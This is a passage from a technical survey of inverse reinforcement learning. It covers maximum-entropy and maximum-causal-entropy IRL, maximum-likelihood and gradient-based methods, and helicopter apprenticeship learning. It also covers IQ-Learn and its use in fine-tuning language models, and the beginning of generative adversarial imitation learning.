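Ramachandran and Amir assumed an exponential model of single choices. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues derived an exponential model of whole paths from the requirement that the learner match the expert's feature expectations. Many distributions over paths meet this requirement, but most favour some paths over others without support from the demonstrations. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, is to choose the distribution that satisfies the known constraints and has the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), so that it assumes as little as possible beyond them. Entropy is highest when all paths ζ are equally likely.

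Let f(ζ) be the feature totals along a path. For deterministic transitions, the problem is to

maximise −Σ_ζ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

subject to Σ_ζ P(ζ)f(ζ) = μ_E and Σ_ζ P(ζ) = 1

To solve it, we attach a multiplier to each constraint, w for the features and λ for the total probability, and set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + w·f(ζ) + λ = 0

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ_ζ exp(w·f(ζ))

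The multipliers w act as reward weights, since w·f(ζ) is the total reward of the path. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

### Feature matching as the optimum

The learner still has to find w, and it can do so by maximising the probability of the demonstrations. Their average log-likelihood is

L(w) = w·μ_E − log Z(w)

The derivative of the first term is μ_E. The derivative of log Z(w) is Σ_ζ f(ζ) exp(w·f(ζ))/Z(w), which is the model's own feature expectations, μ(P_w). So

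∇L = μ_E − μ(P_w)

The gradient of L is the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. It is zero at the optimum, so the two sets of feature expectations are equal there and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. Log Z is convex, so L is concave and any local maximum is also a global maximum.

The 2008 model does not discount. The *Primer* obtains the same gradient with discounted feature expectations by multiplying the log-probability of the action at step t by γ^t. In the two-state example at zero weights, the learner picks each state with probability 1/2 after the first step, so its feature expectations are (1 + 4.5, 4.5) = (5.5, 4.5). The gradient is

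(1, 9) − (5.5, 4.5) = (−4.5, 4.5)

A step of size 0.1 gives the weights (−0.45, 0.45). The learner now goes to B with probability 0.69 and has feature expectations (3.77, 6.23), so the next gradient is (−2.77, 2.77). For an expert that always chooses B, the weights grow without bound, as they did in policy matching.

When the expert moves at every step, the maximum-entropy learner matches the expert's feature expectations with a single policy that goes to B with probability 0.53 from either state. Abbeel and Ng's mixture also matches them, but it stays with one state for a whole run, which the feature totals don't require. The maximum-entropy reward is slightly higher in B, by 0.12, and a planner given that reward would go to B and stay there.

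In practice μ_E is an estimate from a few demonstrations, and matching it exactly may be impossible. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire that allowing a margin of error in each feature expectation is equivalent to penalising the absolute value of its weight. They add that the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy in each feature grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

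### The backward and forward passes

Ziebart and colleagues compute the sum over paths with two passes over the states. This avoids listing the paths, which can number 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, after only fifty steps in the two-state example.

The backward pass finds the total weight of all paths that start in each state. It begins with Z(s) = 1 everywhere and repeats, once for each step of a long fixed horizon,

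Z(s, a) = exp(r(s)) Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a)Z(s′)

Z(s) = Σ_a Z(s, a)

The probability of an action is its share of the weight, π(a|s) = Z(s, a)/Z(s). The forward pass then follows this policy from the starting states. If D_t(s) is the probability of being in s at step t,

D_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_{s,a} D_t(s)π(a|s)P(s′|s, a)

Adding up D_t(s) over the steps gives the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying this number by the state's features and summing over states gives μ(P_w), which the learner uses to compute the gradient. Each pass takes about as much computation as solving the MDP by repeated use of the Bellman equation, and the learner must run both passes after every change in the weights.

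### Paths or single choices

Ziebart and colleagues argue that a model of single choices, as in Bayesian IRL and policy matching, distributes probability badly. Suppose there are three equally good routes to a destination. Routes 1 and 2 share their first road and then split, while route 3 is separate from the start. A model of whole paths gives each route probability 1/3. A model of single choices makes the two first roads equally probable because they have equal Q*, so route 3 has probability 1/2 and routes 1 and 2 have 1/4 each. The probabilities can differ for the return trip. This problem, known as label bias, means that the best behaviour may not be the most probable one.

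The path model has a drawback too, because its predictions depend on what counts as a separate path. If a map divided route 1 into ten nearly identical variants, there would be twelve paths and the probability of route 3 would fall to 1/12, even though a driver would hardly notice the difference between the variants. Which model is better therefore depends on how people choose routes, and Ziebart and colleagues had data on this.

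### The taxi-route experiment

Ziebart and colleagues recorded the movements of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions. Twenty-two features counted the miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. After discarding trips that were too short, too noisy or too circular, they trained on 20% of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

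Each method received a trip's start and end and predicted its route. The table gives the average share of the distance predicted correctly, the share of trips with at least 90% of the distance predicted correctly, and the average log-probability of the actual route. "Choice model" is the exponential model of single actions, and the row below it is for predicting the best route according to that model's weights.

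| Method | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Choice model | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Choice model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. It beat the choice model by only one percentage point of distance, but all the learned models clearly beat the fastest route. The difference in log-probability is more substantial: if the logarithms are natural, maximum entropy gave a typical route nearly three times the probability that the choice model did. To save time, Ziebart and colleagues compared each route only with a limited set of reasonably good ones. The test measures how well the models predict routes, since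 nobody knows the drivers' true reward.

Because the model gives probabilities for routes rather than a single best route, the learner can also use Bayes' rule to infer where a driver is going from the first part of the trip. For example, drivers heading to a destination in the east are unlikely to start by going west, so a westward start makes that destination less probable.

### Random outcomes and maximum causal entropy

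The derivation above assumed that actions have deterministic outcomes. For random transitions, the 2008 method multiplies the weight of each path by the probabilities of its transitions. This approximation assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour. When that assumption fails, the model treats chance outcomes as if the agent had chosen them.

A simplified version of an example in the *Primer* shows the problem. A safe road always has a total reward of 0. A risky road has a total reward of 3 half the time and −100 the other half. The model gives the safe path a weight of e⁰ = 1, the risky path with reward 3 a weight of 0.5e³ ≈ 10, and the risky path with reward −100 almost no weight. It therefore predicts that the agent takes the risky road 91% of the time, although that road's average reward is −48.5.

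Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices. In discounted form, the causal entropy of a policy is

H(π) = E[ −Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) ]

Each action's probability depends only on what the agent knows at the time. The ordinary entropy of a path also includes the randomness of the transitions, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Maximising causal entropy subject to feature matching gives the policy

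π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a)V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

These are the Bellman equations with a smooth maximum in place of the usual one, and researchers call Q and V "soft" values. The 2008 backward pass averages the weights Z(s′) over outcomes, whereas this one averages their logarithms V(s′). The average on the risky road is now −48.5, so the agent takes that road with a probability of about 10⁻²¹. The two methods agree when transitions are deterministic.

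The forward pass and the gradient keep the same form. The *Primer* adds that when transitions are random, the gradient of the likelihood equals the difference in feature expectations only if the demonstrations reflect the true transition probabilities, and a small set of demonstrations may not.

Ziebart and colleagues also prove that this policy minimizes the worst-case log loss in predicting the expert's actions, where the worst case is taken over all expert policies with the observed feature expectations. In a simulated helicopter test, they generated five imperfect hovering flights of 100 steps each by adding noise to an optimal controller. Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The optimal controller for the cost learned by maximum causal entropy did better than the demonstrations under the true cost, and for quadratic costs like this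 one it can never do worse.

### Maximum-likelihood IRL

A third group of methods keeps the model of single choices and looks for the one reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. This is the peak of Ramachandran and Amir's posterior under a uniform prior. It is also policy matching with a different loss. As Ratia and colleagues show, the learner maximises

L(θ) = Σ_{s,a} ρ_E(s)π_E(a|s) log π_θ(a|s)

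where π_θ is Neu and Szepesvári's Boltzmann policy, and ρ_E and π_E are again the expert's visits and action frequencies. Inserting their formula for the derivative of π_θ gives

∇L = β Σ_{s,a} ρ_E(s)(π_E(a|s) − π_θ(a|s))ψ(s, a)

Here ψ is the derivative of Q* from Neu and Szepesvári (2007). For a linear reward, it consists of feature expectations, so this gradient is also a difference between the expert's features and the learner's. But, as in policy matching, the gradient compares their choices separately in each state that the expert visited.

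Lopes and colleagues obtain ψ from the matrix formula that Ratia and colleagues later compared with iteration. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with an average of the action values weighted by their Boltzmann probabilities. This removes the points where the maximum is not differentiable, so Vroman can differentiate each pass of the iteration. Vroman leaves open whether the passes converge over an infinite horizon, and runs a fixed number of them.

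One of Vroman's examples is a 5 × 5 grid with puddles and a single recorded path, which takes a shortest route to the goal and avoids every puddle. Many shortest routes exist, so the path is most probable if the goal has the highest reward and puddles have a lower reward than dry ground, and the method finds such a reward. Lopes and colleagues assign a separate reward to each state and action. Vroman objects that this leaves the rewards of unvisited regions inaccurate, whereas shared features make it possible to estimate rewards across the whole map from one path.

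Vroman also compared seven methods on 16 × 16 grids. With enough demonstrations, maximum likelihood and policy matching earned the most reward. Maximum causal entropy did worse, but it ran for only 100 rounds while the others ran for 1,000, so the test is weak evidence of its merits.

### Log loss and squared loss

The two losses differ most when the expert chooses an action to which the model gives a very low probability. In a state with two actions, if the model gives the expert's choice probability p, the squared loss is 2(1 − p)² and the log loss is −log p. The slope of each loss is the rate at which it falls as the model's value for the chosen action rises relative to its value for the other action, with β = 1.

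| p | Squared loss | Slope | Log loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.32 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.0001 | 2.00 | 0.0004 | 9.21 | 1.00 |

The squared loss is at most 2, and its slope is close to zero when the model is badly wrong. This caused the plateau in the two-state example, where policy matching barely moved from the rewards (5, −5). With the log loss and the same step size, one step moves the rewards to (4.1, −4.1), and the learner soon recovers.

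The log loss also has the larger slope when the model is almost right, at p = 0.99, so training with it continues to correct small errors that have almost no effect under the squared loss. This may partly explain why maximum likelihood avoided the rare, ruinous turns into the wind in Ratia and colleagues' sailing test, though they did not examine this explanation.

The same sensitivity makes the log loss vulnerable to occasional errors in the expert's behavior. Suppose the expert visits two states equally often, and the model values the better action above the other by x in the first state and 10x in the second, where x is the only adjustable number. The expert takes the better action 80% of the time in the first state and 99% in the second. The squared loss is smallest at x = 1.39, which fits the first state exactly but gives an error in the second a probability of one in a million. The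 log loss is smallest at x = 0.86, which raises that probability to about one in 5,000 but predicts the better action in the first state only 70% of the time. If the errors in the second state were accidents of recording, using the log loss makes the learner underestimate how much the expert cares. But if the expert chose those actions, they are evidence that the stakes there are lower than the model assumes, and minimizing the squared loss gives that evidence almost no weight.

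## Methods that avoid solving the decision problem again and again

Maximum-likelihood and Bayesian methods modeled the expert better, but most of them kept the inner loop of Neu and Szepesvári's algorithm, which solves the MDP again whenever the reward changes. This takes little time in a small grid world, but for an aircraft, whose motion is continuous, finding even one solution can be difficult.

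### The helicopter project

Abbeel and Ng's group met this difficulty with a model helicopter. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) reports the first autonomous flips and low-speed rolls, and two "funnels", in which the helicopter circles with its nose or tail pointing at the centre. The reward had 24 features, mostly squared errors in position, speed and orientation, plus penalties on the control inputs and on changes in them.

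To weigh these features, they recorded a pilot and ran the 2004 algorithm. The weights it tried along the way often produced controllers that were unsafe to fly. They therefore chose the weights by hand, adjusting those for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. For the flip, about an hour of tuning gave a controller that worked in simulation but oscillated on the real helicopter. They then increased the penalty on changing the controls, because the pilot's flips did not oscillate.

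Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, give a different account of the helicopter work, in which the team tried the 2004 method, "eventually gave up" and recorded reference flights from human pilots. They conclude that IRL will scale to physical systems only if it avoids the forward problem of computing the best behaviour for a given reward. The helicopter is weaker evidence for this than they suggest. The planner did fail on flips and rolls until the team started it on an artificially easy model of the helicopter and gradually moved to the real one. But Abbeel and colleagues say they abandoned the strict algorithm because of the unsafe weights, and a faster planner would not have made those safe.

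The later work *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) did use reference flights. The team collected about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre and kept about five good ones. They could not average these, because the pilot flew each at a different pace and the average might be physically impossible to fly. Their algorithm treats every flight as a noisy copy of one intended path, stretched or compressed in time, and estimates that path. The reward penalises departures from it. A fairly wide range of reward weights worked, probably because the helicopter could fly the estimated path almost exactly. The team could teach a new manoeuvre in under an hour, and the helicopter often flew better than the pilot.

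### Inferring the value function first

Dvijotham and Todorov's own solution is to infer the expert's value function and calculate the reward from it afterwards. This works for a special class of problems, called linearly solvable MDPs. Such a problem has "passive dynamics" p(s′|s), which describe how the state changes when nobody intervenes. The agent can choose any other transition probabilities π(s′|s), but it pays for the difference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and p. It also pays a cost q(s) in each state. If v(s) is the lowest expected total cost from s, the optimal choice is

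π(s′|s) = p(s′|s) exp(−v(s′)) / Σ_x p(x|s) exp(−v(x))

Given recorded transitions, the learner looks for the v that makes them most probable. The negative log-likelihood is convex in v, and computing it requires no planning. For a task that ends at a goal, the cost then follows from the Bellman equation:

q(s) = v(s) + log Σ_s′ p(s′|s) exp(−v(s′))

In this class of problems, the expert's policy determines the cost, so Ng and Russell's degeneracy disappears, but only because the designer has specified the passive dynamics, which describe what would happen without the expert. The inferred cost depends heavily on these dynamics. Suppose the expert in the two-state example goes to B with probability 0.8 from either state, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the passive dynamics lead to each state half the time, the inferred cost per step is 1.54 higher for A than for B, the same difference that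 policy matching gave. If the passive dynamics already lead to B 80% of the time, the same expert behaviour implies that the two states have equal costs.

Dvijotham and Todorov compared their algorithm, OptV, with Ng and Russell's, Abbeel and Ng's, and the linear program LPAL on grid worlds that were ordinary MDPs, which OptV could only approximate. OptV was the fastest at every grid size. Its policy was 6% worse than the optimal policy on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% worse at size 40. The maximum-entropy method solves the same inverse problem with uniform passive dynamics, so it gave the same result, but it took about 20 times as long.

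On an inverted pendulum, OptV's policy had an average cost of 13.06, against 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and 57.21 for LPAL. The true problem belonged to the class that OptV assumes, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm was restricted to ten actions to limit its running time. All the methods received the optimal transition probabilities. In another pendulum task with 12,000 sampled transitions, OptV did poorly when it stored a separate value for every state, and needed features that it could adapt to the data. These features have to describe long-run values, which are harder to anticipate than immediate costs. Dvijotham and Todorov reply that other methods also need features for the values when their planners have to approximate.

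### Setting the policy gradient to zero

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, Pirotta and Restelli (2016) avoid planning without restricting the type of MDP. They represent the expert's policy with parameters θ. If the expert is optimal, no small change in θ can increase its expected reward, so the gradient of that reward with respect to θ is zero. Their algorithm, Gradient IRL (GIRL), therefore holds the policy fixed and searches for the reward that makes this gradient as small as possible.

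For a linear reward, the expected reward is w·μ(π_θ). Let D be the matrix whose column i is the gradient of the i-th feature expectation with respect to θ. The problem is then to

minimise ½‖Dw‖² subject to w_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i w_i = 1

Without the constraints, w = 0 would always be a solution. The objective is convex, and the learner can estimate D from the demonstrations alone. The estimate depends on how much of each feature tends to follow an action and on how a change in θ would alter the probability of that action.

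For example, suppose an expert stands one metre from a target and moves 0.75 metres towards it. Its reward is a weighted sum of two features, −(1 − a)² for the remaining distance and −a² for effort, where a is the distance moved. At a = 0.75 their derivatives are 0.5 and −1.5. The weights must satisfy 0.5w₁ − 1.5w₂ = 0 and add up to 1, so they are 0.75 and 0.25. The learner finds them without working out what an agent with other weights would do.

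The name GIRL causes some confusion because Ratia and colleagues had already used it in 2012 for their maximum-likelihood method. That method follows the gradient of the likelihood with respect to the reward weights and solves the MDP again after each step. Pirotta and Restelli instead take the gradient with respect to the parameters of the expert's policy, which stay fixed.

Their method assumes that the expert is optimal within the chosen family of policies. If the expert is not, the method returns the weights that would change the policy least, which are reliable only when the remaining gradient is small. The constraint on the weights rules out negative values, though Pirotta and Restelli say it loses no generality. The designer therefore has to know the sign of each feature, as in Syed and Schapire's game.

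In the two-state example with one indicator per state, going to B more often raises B's total by exactly as much as it lowers A's. If the expert sometimes errs, the gradient is therefore zero only when the weights are equal. Pirotta and Restelli remove such redundant features in advance. But if only the indicator for B remains, the constraint gives it a weight of 1, even when the expert prefers A.

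They tested the method on linear-quadratic control, in which the state changes linearly with the action and the cost is a sum of squares. The problems had 2 to 20 dimensions, and the expert's policy was known. The estimated weights came closer to the true ones as the number of recorded episodes rose from 10 to 1,000. The quality of the gradient estimates mattered more than the number of episodes in the two-dimensional problem, where a crude estimator gave larger errors with 1,000 episodes than a less noisy one did with 10.

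For linear rewards, a second version called PGIRL finds w directly as a vector that D maps to zero. With 1,000 episodes in five dimensions, it took about 1.7 seconds, while the iterative version took between 4 minutes and an hour. When the learner also had to estimate the policy from the demonstrations, the error still fell with more data, except with one combination of policy family and gradient estimator.

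In the mountain-car test, the expert acted at random 10% of the time. The learner fitted a policy to the demonstrations, inferred a reward from 49 Gaussian features and planned once with that reward. With very few samples, it reached the goal in fewer steps than four other methods, including a classifier that copied the expert. With more samples, it ranked in the middle because the inferred reward favoured low speeds near the goal. Two of the other methods supplemented the demonstrations with data generated by a heuristic.

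A zero gradient is also a weak test of optimality, since the gradient is zero at the worst policy as well as the best. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli therefore add a second-order condition in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Among the rewards that make the gradient zero, they choose the one that most penalises departures from the expert's policy. Their method also constructs the reward features itself.

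Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, observe an agent that is still learning, rather than an optimal expert, and assume that it changes its policy in the direction of the gradient. In the example above, an agent that starts at a = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1 and moves to 0.55 must have a gradient of 0.5. The gradient at the starting point is w₁ − w₂, so the weights are again 0.75 and 0.25, although the agent has not yet reached the best action.

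### One Q-function for the reward and the policy

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from the soft Bellman equations of maximum causal entropy. Those equations find Q for a known reward, and finding it takes planning. In the other direction, a subtraction is enough:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a)V(s′), where V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

Any Q-function therefore determines a reward and the policy that is optimal for that reward. The learner can adjust Q alone, without having to solve for the optimal policy each time the reward changes. Adversarial methods, by contrast, alternate between training a policy and training a discriminator.

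With a penalty on the square of the reward, the objective is to

maximise E[r(s, a) − αr(s, a)²] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

where the first expectation is over the expert's state-action pairs, s₀ is the starting state and α sets the strength of the penalty. Garg and colleagues prove that this is concave in Q. The objective also has a simpler form. Along the expert's runs, the differences V(s) − γV(s′) add up, with discounting, to V(s₀). Replacing the last term with their average cancels everything in r except Q(s, a) − V(s), which is log π(a|s). So the learner maximises

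E[log π(a|s) − αr(s, a)²]

The first term is the objective of behavioural cloning. The second links each state to the next by keeping log π(a|s) + V(s) close to γV(s′).

This form also shows that the method can learn a reward that does not transfer. For the expert that goes to B and stays there, neither term can be above zero, and the objective approaches zero when the reward is 0 for the expert's choices and a very large negative number for all others. Such a reward describes the expert's actions but does not favor being in B, so it fails when the two actions in A are swapped. This solution is possible because Garg and colleagues do not restrict the form of the reward.

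Garg and colleagues report that the recovered rewards correlated strongly with the true ones on standard benchmarks. Their method learned from a single demonstration in the offline setting, where the learner has only recorded data. On Atari games, it did three to seven times better than earlier methods with a third of the interaction. It assumes that the demonstrations represent the expert's behaviour well. When transitions are random, the reward depends on an average over next states, and a single recorded next state gives only a noisy estimate of it.

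Another objection to using Q is that a Q-function depends on how the environment works, while a reward need not, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*. A learner that derives the reward from Q therefore has to learn the environment's effects and then subtract them. If the demonstrations come from several environments, such as different stretches of terrain, it is unclear whether the rewards obtained this way would agree.

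### Starting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues keep the search over rewards but make the planning easier by letting the learner start from states that the expert visited. They prove that in the worst case, standard IRL needs a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the length of the task. For example, in a lock with 30 switches that each have two positions, a learner that gets a reward only for the full correct sequence may have to try about a billion combinations. If it can start with the first 29 switches already set correctly, it can learn the last one in two attempts and work backwards, so 60 attempts are enough.

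One of their algorithms works backward from the last step to the first. At each step, it places the learner in a state that the expert reached at that step, tries a random action and then follows the policies already learned for the later steps. A second algorithm learns a single policy for all steps by drawing the starting time at random. The number of interactions in each round grows only polynomially with the length of the task.

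The new algorithms have a weaker guarantee than standard IRL. If the average training error is ε, the learner's loss over T steps can be as large as εT², because a learner that trains only from the expert's states may not know how to recover from its own mistakes. The loss of standard IRL grows only in proportion to T. Behavioural cloning has the same T² bound and needs no interaction, so the new algorithms are useful only where knowing the later policies helps. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a track with three rows, where the learner earns a reward in the top two and the expert stays in the middle. Suppose the task has 100 steps and the learner's policy for the second step slips down a row 10% of the time. A clone goes straight ahead on the first step and loses about 10 units of reward on average, while a learner that has tried out its later policy moves up first and loses nothing.

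Their practical method, FILTER, starts some episodes from the expert's states and the rest from the ordinary starting states. They gave it 25 demonstrations and compared it with cloning and an improved adversarial method on simulated walking robots and mazes. Cloning would have matched the expert on the walking tasks, so they made these harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. FILTER found good policies faster than the adversarial method in four of the five environments. An even mix of starts worked best for walking, while always starting from the expert's states worked best in the mazes, where exploration is hardest.

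Despite the paper's title, FILTER still runs reinforcement learning under changing rewards. It also assumes that the learner can be reset to any chosen state, which is easy in most simulators but often impossible with a real robot. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore uses techniques from offline reinforcement learning to keep the learner close to the expert's data without such resets.

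### Fine-tuning language models

Text generation suits these methods unusually well. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same next state, so the learner knows the transitions exactly. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning in this setting.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted IQ-Learn to this setting. Their loss is

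E[−log π(a|s) + λ(log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′))²]

which is the simplified objective above with the sign reversed. At λ = 0 it is ordinary fine-tuning. The change needs no second network, because the model's raw scores for the possible tokens serve as Q. In ordinary fine-tuning, adding the same number to all these scores has no effect. Here it changes V, so the extra term gives that number a meaning.

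They tested T5 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters on XSUM (summarising news articles) and GSM8k (school mathematics problems). They also trained a small PaLM 2 model on GSM8k, TLDR (summarising online posts) and WMT22 (translating English into German, with 285 million examples). The baselines were ordinary fine-tuning, with and without a bonus for randomness, and an adversarial method for T5 only.

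The IRL models matched or slightly outperformed models given ordinary fine-tuning, with clearer gains in mathematics, and their answers to a given prompt were more varied. The gains were larger when there were few examples or the answers were long. On the smallest subsets of XSUM, the ordinary models got worse as training went on, while the IRL models did not. The adversarial method worked with T5 only after ordinary fine-tuning, and it was very hard to stabilise with PaLM 2.

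Ordinary fine-tuning remains competitive when data are plentiful and variety has little value. For PaLM 2, it matched the IRL models at lower levels of accuracy. Its updates were also faster, taking 189 milliseconds for the smallest T5 model and 1,031 for the largest, compared with 196 and 1,355 with IRL. Letting the model generate its own text during training made each update take three to five times as long as an ordinary one. This increased variety but hardly improved performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that performance barely improved because a model cannot delete a wrong token, so practice after a mistake teaches it little about how to recover. They did not test whether the added variety helps in later training, which was one of their reasons for wanting it.

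They then checked whether the extracted rewards are related to text quality. The table gives the rank correlation between a text's total reward and its score on the task, where 1 is perfect agreement. ROUGE-1 and BLEU measure overlap with a reference text. The IRL models in this test trained partly on their own output.

| Task and score | IRL | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
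| WMT22, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8k, correct answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The figure for GSM8k is probably low because its scoring depends only on the final number. Wulfmeier and colleagues think the rewards could help with later training on human preferences. But these rewards contain less new information than one might infer from the table. If there is no discounting and the value after the last token is zero, the total reward of a text equals the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that depends on the prompt, so the reward ranks the answers to one prompt exactly as the model's own probabilities do.

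Later work studies when recorded demonstrations are enough. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) studies offline imitation under the assumption that the learner knows a class of functions containing the Q-function of every policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves that if the learner knows only that the class contains the expert's Q-function, no offline algorithm can succeed on some problems. So with only recorded data, a Q-based method has no general advantage over cloning, and any advantage depends on what the designer knows about the task.

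IRL is now also used to study and correct a model's goals. Sun and van der Schaar's review, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), covers its use in training language models after their initial training. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) proposes a Bayesian framework for verifying and refining a language model's objectives. A distribution over rewards can show an auditor which preferences the data leave uncertain. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a Bayesian method that works in higher-dimensional problems than any before it and uses the remaining uncertainty to choose which demonstrations to request next.

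## Generative adversarial imitation learning (2016)

Two papers from 2016 introduced another way to avoid repeated planning. They kept the loop of Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm but replaced each full round of planning with a small improvement to the learner's policy. They eventually replaced the linear reward with a neural-network classifier as well. The resulting method is called generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

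### The 2004 loop as a game

In a note on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compares Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with his own proposal for training a system to imitate a person. He describes theirs as a zero-sum game between a classifier that tries to recognise the expert and a learner that tries to fool it.

The classifier has to train against all the earlier policies, because otherwise the classifier and the learner can cycle. In the two-state example, this happens with the expert that moves at every step, which has feature expectations (5.26, 4.74). If the learner stays in A, with feature expectations (10, 0), the best classifier favours B. The learner then moves to B and stays there, which gives (1, 9), and a classifier trained only on that policy favours A. The learner returns to A, and the cycle repeats. If the classifier trains on both policies, no weights separate the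 expert from both, and the algorithm stops.

Neural networks have the same problem. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which trains a language model against a classifier, lists cycling and forgetting as common failures. It addresses them by training the classifier on a mixture of recent and older outputs.

Christiano also notes that imitation can fail when the learner cannot do everything the expert can. Suppose a human player sometimes collects a star in a video game, and the learner cannot. The classifier may learn to label anyone who collects a star as human. The learner then tries to collect stars and scores few points, even if it could have matched the player's score. Abbeel and Ng avoid this by assuming that the planner does at least as well as the expert under any linear reward. Christiano suggests that the expert inspect the classifier and adapt, in this case by no longer collecting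 stars.

### One objective for the earlier methods

Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, wrote the earlier algorithms in a common form. They use costs, which are negative rewards, and assume that the true cost belongs to a class C. The learner's problem is to

minimise over π: max_{c in C} ( E_π[c] − E_πE[c] )

where E_π[c] is the expected discounted total cost of policy π, and π_E is the expert's policy. The maximum is the most by which the learner could be worse than the expert. If it is zero or less, the learner does at least as well as the expert under every cost in the class.

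For linear costs w·φ, the gap is w·(μ(π) − μ_E), and the algorithm depends on which weights the designer allows:

- If ‖w‖ ≤ 1, the worst weights point in the direction of μ(π) − μ_E, and the maximum is ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖. Minimising this distance is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.
- If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the worst choice puts all the weight on the feature with the largest excess, and the maximum is max_i (μ_i(π) − μ_{E,i}). Minimising it is Syed and Schapire's game, with costs in place of rewards.

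The earlier iterative algorithms responded to each cost with an optimal policy. Ho and colleagues instead adjust the parameters θ of a policy by gradient descent. The gradient of a maximum is the gradient of whichever function attains it, so the learner can treat the worst cost c* as fixed:

∇_θ E_πθ[c*] = E_πθ[ ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) Q_c*(s, a) ]

Here Q_c*(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. The learner can estimate the gradient by running its policy, so the method is model-free, meaning that it needs access to the environment but not the transition probabilities.

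Gradient descent guarantees only a local minimum, but on 64 × 64 grids the learned policies performed at least 98% as well as those from LPAL, the linear program that finds the global minimum. On a grid with 65,536 states, training took about 4 minutes, compared with 10 for LPAL.

The gradient estimates are noisy, and plain gradient descent learned slowly in continuous problems. Ho and colleagues therefore adapted trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a form of natural gradient that limits how much each step can change the policy. Using TRPO, they trained a neural network to imitate human driving styles from 610 simulated sensor readings. The imitation was rough in places. In the evasive style, the human averaged 150 km/h and the network averaged 110 km/h. An older method that had a full model of the environment matched the human's speed.

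These experiments used only linear costs. Ho and colleagues noted that the cost acts as an adversary, as in generative adversarial networks (GANs), and that a much larger class of costs might allow exact imitation.

### From IRL to matching occupancy measures

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, allowed any function of the state and action as a cost. With so much freedom, IRL overfits a finite set of demonstrations, so they added a convex penalty ψ(c), called a regulariser. Maximum causal entropy IRL then chooses the cost c that

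maximises −ψ(c) + min_π ( E_π[c] − H(π) ) − E_πE[c]

Reinforcement learning with that cost gives the policy that minimises E_π[c] − H(π). Ho and Ermon proved that the two steps together produce the policy that

minimises −H(π) + ψ*(d_π − d_E)

where d_π and d_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert, and ψ*(x) = max_c (x·c − ψ(c)) is the convex conjugate of ψ. So IRL followed by reinforcement learning amounts to matching the expert's occupancy measure, and ψ determines how to measure the mismatch.

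To prove this, we write both steps in terms of one function. A policy's expected cost is the sum of d_π(s, a)c(s, a) over all state-action pairs, so let

L(d, c) = −H(d) − ψ(c) + Σ_{s,a} (d(s, a) − d_E(s, a)) c(s, a)

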